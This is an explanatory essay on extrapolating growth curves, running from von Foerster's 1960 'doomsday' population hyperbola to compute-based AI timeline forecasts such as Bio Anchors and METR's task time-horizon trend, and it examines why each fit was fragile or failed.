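Ecologists often assume that crowding slows growth, as in a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for creatures such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, which compete for limited food. They argued that people might be different because people communicate. Humans can join forces until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature, and a larger population may be better at that game. The growth rate per head, a, would then rise with the population N:

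a = a₀N^(1/k)

Putting this into the ordinary growth equation, dN/dt = aN, gives a hyperbola:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

The curve reaches infinity at t₀, which they called doomsday. They fitted the three constants by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, and got t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, K = 179 billion ± 14 billion and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half of the time left before t₀.

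The forecast date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and the exact day was chosen as a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The population scientist Joel Cohen, interviewed for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), pointed out that the stated error of five and a half years could not support such a precise date.

### When the curve stopped fitting

The table compares the formula with United Nations population estimates, both for the middle of the year.

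| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth over the decade, formula | Growth over the decade, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 18% | 23% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 21% | 20% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 27% | 20% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 37% | 16% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 60% | 14% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 155% | 12% |

For three decades the real population was larger than the forecast. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*). The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), estimates that population fell behind the formula in about 1993, halfway to the predicted date.

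Other writers date the failure much earlier. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence became evident from the late 1970s, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says it began within a few years of the 1960 paper. The two right-hand columns explain most of this disagreement. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s (Shendruk, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, 2026), but the formula required it to keep rising. From the 1970s on, the population grew more slowly in every decade than the formula required. But it had entered the 1970s about 12% above the curve, so the curve took some twenty years to catch up. Someone comparing growth rates could therefore have seen the problem well before someone comparing totals.

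Refitting the curve could hide the problem for even longer. By 2010, the original formula was already 60% too high, yet *Hominid evolution* (2010) found no clearly observable deviation from the hyperbola up to that year, using a longer time scale and a later date of infinity than the 1960 paper.

World Bank data put the population at 8.06 billion in 2023, and it has since grown by roughly 70 million a year, so it was about 8.3 billion in November 2026. The formula gives 479 billion for the middle of 2026 and has no finite value at t₀. Even if t₀ is moved to 2032, the late end of its stated error range, and K stays the same, the formula gives 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the actual population. The ± 5.50 years measured how precisely the 24 estimates determined the date of infinite population, assuming there was one.

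Recalculating the date from current growth also changes it, because the time left on a hyperbola with k = 1 is 1 divided by the growth rate. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) revisits a 1975 paper that used this relationship and counted 54 years from 1972, which again gave 2026. With today's growth rate of about 0.84%, the same calculation puts infinity about 120 years away.

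### What critics said, and what they missed

Demographers objected at once. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reprints part of a news story from *Science*, recounts one objection, that a population cannot double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. That is true, but the formula's doubling time does not fall to nine months until mid-2025. The objection proves that the curve must fail before t₀ but is little help in predicting whether it would fail in 1970 or 2020.

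The public health expert Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The forecast did prove unreliable, but later than Dorn expected, since world population stayed close to the curve for another thirty years. Even that long fit was not good evidence that population would become infinite on the predicted date. The formula was within about 4% of the true population in 1990, but by 2010 it was more than 50% too high.

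As a test of their forecast, von Foerster and colleagues calculated how closely earlier figures could have predicted doomsday from the evidence available in their time. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. These errors were measured against the paper's own forecast date, not an observed doomsday, so the exercise was not an out-of-sample test and could show at most that the fitted date was becoming more stable.

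"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also argued that 1960 was a safer time to predict from, because the forecast extended only 4% beyond the last observation. The 4% is a share of the years since the birth of Christ, a date with no special connection to population growth. The extrapolation was infinitely long when measured in doublings, because a population must double infinitely many times to become infinite.

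It is debatable how seriously they meant the forecast. The paper's subtitle makes it conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, and they titled their 1962 reply to critics "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek argument for doing something about population growth. The paper does end by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the population steady. But they also expressed considerable confidence that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, so they seem to have been sincere in claiming that nothing external would stop the growth.

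According to the paper, people would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family, to hold the population constant. MacEachern reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The population is still growing, partly because death rates fell too. Cohen says the forecast failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation has no term for that choice, and in it a larger population only leads to faster growth.

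*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola as an approximation to a more general growth equation. The approximation holds only while the population is small compared with a certain constant, so it fails near the date when the hyperbola predicts an infinite population.

### One long acceleration or several periods

The 1960 paper fitted a single curve to two thousand years of population growth. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and needed several curves. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE and then sped up slowly. Around 1700 the annual increase in population roughly quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Only the years from 1700 to 2000 fit a fast hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2030.

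The curve that Yakovenko fitted to the data up to 1700 undermines the claim about Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. It reaches infinity in the year 3130. A forecaster with those data would have missed the 2026 date by eleven centuries, because the data did not yet include the change that made 2026 look plausible.

Yakovenko's own forecast has a similar weakness. It changes the hyperbolic formula so that the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines, instead of reaching infinity. The new curve fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well. But its formula fixes the peak in the year when the old curve would have reached infinity, and the population has probably passed 8.23 billion already.

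The debate about economic growth also centres on whether history contains one acceleration or several separate periods. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* reports that world output from year 1 to 1973 follows an even steeper hyperbola than population, with output inversely proportional to the square of the time left before the curve reaches infinity. The fit stops in 1973, around the time population growth began to fall short of von Foerster's curve.

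In 2020 David Roodman, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a more careful version in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Roodman's equation lets the growth rate depend on the size of the economy and adds random shocks at every step, so a bad century has lasting effects. It includes ordinary exponential growth as a special case, so the data could have ruled out a divergence. Roodman fitted it to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The median simulated path reached infinity in 2047, and most did so within about two decades of that year. Roodman did not expect infinite output, but concluded that the long-run record gives little support to the idea that steady growth is the natural state of the world economy.

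That is a reasonable use of the model, but the spread of dates comes from random shocks inside one equation and leaves out most of the doubt about the ancient figures. Nobody measured world output in antiquity. Economic historians multiply a rough population estimate by an assumed income near subsistence, so the early output series mostly repeats the population series. Ben Garfinkel, in the 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objected that many of the early population figures are little better than guesses. Garfinkel also argued that a few distinct periods, with farming and then industry each raising the growth rate, fit the record about as well as one continuous acceleration does. Yakovenko's break around 1700 fits this view too. If growth came in separate steps, the date at which a single smooth curve diverges has no particular meaning.

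In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that should appear if information technology were about to cause runaway growth, rather than extending a curve. As machines replaced workers, for example, capital should receive a rising share of income and productivity growth should accelerate. Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth had not sped up, and most of the tests came out negative, so Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. The tests used data from before the current generation of AI, so they can't show whether one is near now. Their advantage over a fitted hyperbola is that they can come out negative, and anyone can repeat them as new data arrive.

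### Hyperbolas fitted to five AI series

Pedersen's half-joking essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (February 2026) applied von Foerster's method to AI. Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to each of five series: scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge; the amount of AI-generated text a dollar buys; the gaps between major model releases; the share of code written with the programming assistant Copilot; and the number of preprints about "emergent" behaviour over the previous twelve months. Pedersen then set up a countdown, precise to the millisecond, to a date in 2034.

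Pedersen's essay discloses more about its method than many serious forecasts do. Pedersen first looked for the single date that best fitted all five series together. The best date was always infinitely far off, because a hyperbola with a very distant date is nearly a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. The computer therefore returned the latest date in its search range. Pedersen then examined each series separately and counted it only if the fit was best at some finite date and got worse for later ones. Only the preprint count passed, so the forecast date depended on it alone. When a reader found errors in three of the MMLU scores, correcting them did not change the date.

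So the 2034 date reflects how much researchers were writing about AI. Pedersen draws the same conclusion and adds that the machines are improving at a constant rate while people react to them at an accelerating rate.

The fits don't support either half of that addition. An MMLU score cannot exceed 100%, so it could not have followed a hyperbola for long, however fast AI was improving. Pedersen took the logarithm of the text-per-dollar series before fitting it, so its straight line means exponential growth. The Copilot series had only two points, and a hyperbola of this type can be made to fit two points perfectly.

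The preprint count is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test distinguishes curves from straight lines but not hyperbolas from exponentials. Suppose a series doubles every year, from 1 in year 0 to 64 in year 6. It is exponential and never reaches infinity, yet Pedersen's procedure finds a clear best date for it to do so, at about year 7.3. Exponential growth in the number of papers could therefore have produced the preprint result.

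## Forecasting transformative AI from computing power

Forecasters often use computing power, or compute, to estimate when advanced AI will arrive, because they can count it. They count the floating-point operations (FLOP) a computer performs while training a model. Extending the trend in that count gives a date only if the forecaster also specifies how many operations advanced AI will need. Researchers can measure how fast compute is growing, but they have to assume the required amount until somebody builds the system.

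### A doubling time of 3.4 months

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published "AI and Compute", a study of the compute behind well-known AI results. Its main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. Over that period the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. The original wording, preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), gave the doubling time as 3.5 months and added that doubling every 18 months, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have produced only a 12-fold increase.

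The individual estimates were rough, but this mattered little because Amodei and Hernandez aimed to get each one right to within a factor of two or three, which is at most about one and a half of the 18 doublings. The choice of systems mattered more. They picked about 15 that were well known and used a lot of compute for their time, and left out several important results that used little compute. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training that paper's model took about 1/900 of the compute they estimated for an earlier translation system.

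They expected cost to end the trend eventually. The largest training runs already used hardware worth several million dollars, and the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds. They thought this left room for several more years of growth, though they warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. There was not much room, because even if the price of computation halved every 18 months, a developer doubling its compute every 3.4 months would have to spend about seven times as much each year. Starting from $5 million, its spending would pass $1 trillion in about six years.

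Growth slowed long before that. AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, and AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as many, or about 1.4 × 10²³. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took roughly 10²³, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). If the trend had continued for the two and a half years between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, the largest run would have been about 450 times the size of AlphaGo Zero's. The research group Epoch AI reports evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it.

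Later researchers fitted longer records and found slower growth. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used more than 120 systems and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports 4.1-fold annual growth since 2010 for the most notable models, or a doubling every 5.9 months. For leading language models alone, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports fivefold annual growth since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

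All of these fits are exponential, so they differ in slope, and that difference compounds. Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months gives about 200,000-fold growth, compared with about 1,500-fold for a doubling time of 5.7 months.

OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. A forecaster in 2012 who extended the older trend would have expected a sixfold increase by the end of 2017, but the actual increase was 300,000-fold. Someone who extended the newer trend from 2018 would have greatly overestimated later growth.

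### How Bio Anchors produces a date

In the 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. "AI and Compute" had not predicted when any particular kind of AI would arrive. Cotra estimated the year in which a developer could afford the compute to train transformative AI, but shared the work as a *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that the numbers were still in flux.

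Cotra began by estimating how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Since nobody had trained such a model, Cotra used the human brain as a guide. There are several ways to count the computation that "trained" a brain, and they give very different answers. Epoch AI's summary of the report lists these medians and weights:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
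|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | as much compute as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | a brain-sized model, tasks lasting up to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
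| Neural network, long horizon | a brain-sized model, tasks lasting up to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | as much compute as all animals' nervous systems performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural network anchors. For these, she estimated how many operations a brain performs per second, and assumed that the model would need about as many to process a second's worth of experience. The total compute is this number multiplied by the seconds of experience needed for training. The amount of experience depends on the size of the model and on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how long the model must work before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. Cotra considered horizon lengths from one second to a billion seconds, or about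 32 years, and called the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

Cotra then projected what a developer could afford. After a rapid scale-up until 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

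The last step combines the threshold distribution with the forecast of how much computation a developer could afford. If a developer could afford 10³³ operations in some year, the probability that transformative AI is affordable by then is the share of the threshold distribution below 10³³. The probability came to about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

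In 2022, Cotra moved the median to about 2040. Cotra has since forecast a weaker milestone than transformative AI for 2031 or 2032. In 2026, Cotra also made shorter-range forecasts of the length of tasks AI can do and how much it speeds up research. In 2023, Tom Davidson published an extended Bio Anchors model in which AI helps to develop better AI. This change brought the model's median forward from 2053 to 2043.

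### The measured trend and the assumed threshold

Available compute is the trend-fitted part of Bio Anchors. Spending, prices and algorithmic efficiency all have past records, so a forecaster can extend them and check the result a few years later. The threshold has no such record, and while more data on chip prices improves the estimate of available compute, it doesn't help decide whether the threshold is 10³² or 10³⁵ operations.

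How much the threshold matters depends on the growth rate. If compute grows by the same factor every year, then

years until the threshold = log(threshold ÷ compute today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose the largest training run in 2020 used 10²³ operations, and that *effective compute* (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grows 3.6-fold, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, a year. A threshold of 10³² is nine orders of magnitude higher, so effective compute reaches it after about 16 years (9 ÷ 0.556), in 2036. Raising the threshold 1,000-fold, to 10³⁵, adds 5.4 years (3 ÷ 0.556). The table repeats the calculation at two other growth rates.

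| Growth in effective compute | Reaches 10³² | Reaches 10³⁵ | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold a year | 2044 | 2052 | 7.9 years |
| 3.6-fold a year | 2036 | 2042 | 5.4 years |
| 10.7-fold a year | 2029 | 2032 | 2.9 years |

The lowest rate is roughly the product of Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025. The calculation is simpler than Cotra's model because it leaves out the early scale-up and the later limits on growth.

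A thousandfold error in the threshold therefore moves the date by a few years, while an error in the growth rate can move it by decades if the threshold is far away. The choice of threshold still matters, because the medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³, which is 23 years at 3.6-fold annual growth. Averaging tends to improve repeated measurements of the same quantity, but it doesn't remove this problem because the anchors are rival answers to the question of what to measure.

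We can test a threshold against experience only once compute has passed it. At 10.7-fold growth, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ in about 2025, and AI had not transformed the world by then. This is evidence against that anchor, which Cotra already thought unlikely, but it is very little evidence for or against the others.

David Schneider-Joseph raised another objection to the threshold, reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the AI of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate relied on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If so, the calculation's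 starting point was not tied to the year from which Cotra extended the trend.

### What went wrong

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with later data, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander judged that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of computation. They had not accounted for training runs getting longer, which added some growth. Their large mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when the measured figure was about 200%. Altogether, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of almost 700 over six years.

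Cotra based the 30% mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet's performance at classifying images. The compute needed had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers could not directly optimize for a goal nobody had reached, so she lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. But matching a 2012 image classifier was a poor proxy, because it was an easy task by 2020 and many of the possible gains had already been made. Alexander cites later research in which measured algorithmic progress varies tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

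Cotra had acknowledged that this estimate was weak, writing that algorithmic progress had received the least attention of the model's four main components. The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed the same weakness at the time and warned that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two weak numbers.

Alexander argues that Cotra could not have done much better, because Hernandez and Brown's was the only suitable study, and that even their unadjusted figure would have given too late a date. He is right about the AlexNet figure, which would have raised the expected growth only from 3.6-fold to about 4.7-fold a year. But OpenAI's account of the same study also reports faster progress in other areas. In translation, the compute needed for a given performance fell 61-fold in three years, or about fourfold a year. These comparisons covered shorter periods, so Cotra had some reason to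 give them less weight, but they could still have justified a much wider range.

Cotra's Bio Anchors model gave the threshold a distribution covering many orders of magnitude, but it used single fixed values for core trends such as algorithmic efficiency and the halving time of compute prices. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research argued in 2022 that this made the model overconfident. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2030, a date Alexander describes as roughly the current median among forecasters. The model's largest error turned out to be in the trends it had treated as known.

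Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. This oversimplifies the correction, because faster growth in compute and algorithms moved Crox's date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox got the rest of the change by lowering the threshold about 5,000-fold, based on an estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox acknowledged that this estimate was hard to ground in data, so the corrected forecast also depends on an assumed threshold.

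None of this proves that 2050 was the wrong date. The retrospective compares Cotra's inputs with measurements, but transformative AI has not arrived, so it can compare the date only with newer forecasts.

### Whether the exercise was worth doing

Alexander defends Cotra's model. Cotra predicted that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs and foresaw much of the growth in spending, at a time when many people doubted both. With better values for compute growth and algorithmic progress, the model would have given a date close to those that forecasters now favour. Alexander also objects to readers who treated the model's flaws as a reason to expect nothing unusual, because an uncertain forecast can be wrong in either direction. The evidence since then points to an earlier date than the model gave.

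Another defence is that the model's structure is useful even to people who reject its numbers. A commenter on the *Draft report on AI timelines* compared it to a climate model rather than an extrapolation of past temperatures. Someone who thinks that data is scarcer than compute, for example, can enter a higher threshold and a different rate of improvement. The same commenter thought that Cotra's compute requirements were substantially too high. The model makes such disagreements about the threshold explicit, but it can't settle them.

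Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the method. He did not trust the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. If the existing approach needed until the 2050s, he thought researchers would probably find a better one first. Alexander replies that no such shift has occurred, although the reasoning models introduced in 2024 noticeably sped up progress on some measures. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute alone was therefore an incomplete guide to capability, even if Alexander is right that the change was too small to undermine a forecast spanning twelve orders of magnitude.

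A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had shaped Cotra's result, and that if Cotra had started with faster algorithmic progress, some other input would have changed to keep the date respectable. Alexander answered that Cotra had little freedom to choose the rate of algorithmic progress. The reader responded that Cotra's 2022 update had shortened the forecast through about five changes, none of which was a simple increase in algorithmic progress, and that the model must therefore have left room for judgement. This exchange doesn't establish what influenced Cotra. But when reasonable inputs can move the median by decades, the median partly reflects the forecaster's opinions.

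### Compute growth in 2026

The supply of AI chips is still growing exponentially, but more slowly than in 2023. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Nvidia brought out its H100 chip. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

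Extending the 2023 rate for three years would have predicted a 216-fold increase in quarterly sales, compared with about 16-fold at the later rate. Other measures of compute have their own rates:

| Series | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Total capacity of AI chips | since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
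| Largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Capacity sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6-fold | about 5 months |
| Capacity sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

All of these Epoch AI estimates can be correct, because they measure different things over different periods. A forecaster who needs "the growth rate of compute" has to choose the one that fits the question. For Bio Anchors, the relevant rate is the growth of training compute, and chip sales are an imperfect proxy for that. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers' work on frontier models. Chips also differ in the tasks they suit. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

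Even so, training compute cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. A share that started at 1% would reach 100% in less than seven years. This resembles the cost argument of 2018, with chips as the limit instead of money. Developers also have to plan further ahead, because they could once rent the computers they needed but now have to build data centres, the largest of which take about two years. Epoch AI has argued that these longer lead times will slow the growth of training compute.

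If training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving threefold, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. The wait for a threshold 1,000 times today's level would then grow from 2.6 years to 3.4, and the wait for one a billion times today's level would grow from 7.7 years to 10.3.

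## What METR's time horizon measures

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, rather than by an input such as training compute. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. In March 2025 METR reported that the length AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its chart is now among the best known in the field, and several forecasts of sudden change, including the AI 2027 scenario, build on it.

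### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people from a second to about 30 hours. It pays professionals to complete them as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average suited to values that differ by large factors. For tasks without usable times, it relies mainly on expert estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such tasks at 29%. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

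Next METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The logistic curves in earlier sections rose over time, whereas this one falls as tasks get longer, from nearly 100% success to nearly zero. The formula in METR's note on its modelling assumptions simplifies to:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls with task length. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

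Suppose a model succeeds on 89% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 11% of 16-hour tasks. A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 matches all four numbers. The 50% horizon is therefore two hours, although none of the tasks was two hours long. The 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If a model released a year later has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the horizon has doubled three times in 12 months, so the doubling time is four months.

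METR plots the logarithm of each model's time horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the points could have formed a different pattern. The Ditlevsens' equation, by contrast, included a tipping point regardless of the data.

The horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can manage, though people often take it for the time an AI can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean a 50% chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed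 every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The 80% horizon also contains less new information than it seems to. The curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom can't change independently. METR (2026) acknowledges that a model that gets better at very long tasks may therefore get a lower 80% horizon.

### A doubling time that depends on the tasks

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes 73 added tasks, 15 removed and 53 changed. The number of tasks longer than eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

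| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth a year, old tasks | Growth a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

The top row hardly changes because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, most of the AI models are the same under both task sets, so much of the difference comes from the measurement. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Doubling every 89 days instead of every 109 raises growth over two years from roughly 100-fold to roughly 300-fold. The starting date matters even more. With the new tasks, moving it from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half.

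In November 2026 METR published results from a second task set, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented them as evidence about how far AI can speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days from January and almost the same as the 109 days from the original tasks. Because the tasks differ, the change from 89 to 110 days is poor evidence of a slowdown.

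These results also allow a rough out-of-sample test. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, whose Bio Anchors model appeared in the previous section and who now works at METR, forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The result of a working week, or about 40 hours, is at the top of that range and at least twice what the long-run trend implied. However, it comes from a different task set, which may explain part of the miss.

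### When the tasks ran out

Fitting a success curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model passes nearly every task, the data show that its horizon is long but put only a loose upper bound on it. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 12 hours. Its first estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours.

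In March 2026 METR found that its fitting procedure had included an unintended penalty, which made every success curve a little too shallow. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The Ditlevsens' penalty had far larger effects, but in both cases a setting that few readers would notice shifted the headline result.

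Even 12 hours was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this result did much to create the impression that progress was accelerating. But the interval for Opus 4.6 starts below GPT-5.2's estimate of about six hours. METR tested both models on the same tasks, which makes their ranking, but not the size of the jump, more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the original estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

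Since May 2026, METR has labelled measurements above 16 hours with this task set as unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could take the time off. METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. It used estimates for the other 26, and these tasks determine the horizons of the strongest models.

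### Solid slopes and shaky hours

METR calculates its intervals by resampling the task families, the tasks and the attempts. The intervals show how much the horizon might change with another set of similar tasks. METR considers this the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The intervals don't cover errors in the human times or the choice of success curve.

Because METR fits a logistic curve, a model's 50% horizon can fall when its performance improves. AI models occasionally fail trivial tasks. A curve that predicts 99.9% success on short tasks fits these failures badly, so the fitted curve becomes shallower everywhere and crosses 50% later. When METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

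In its note, METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. These lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A version with one slope for all models best predicted results on unseen task families, so estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

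The human times are noisy too. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. So the tasks that look longest probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's correction for this lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

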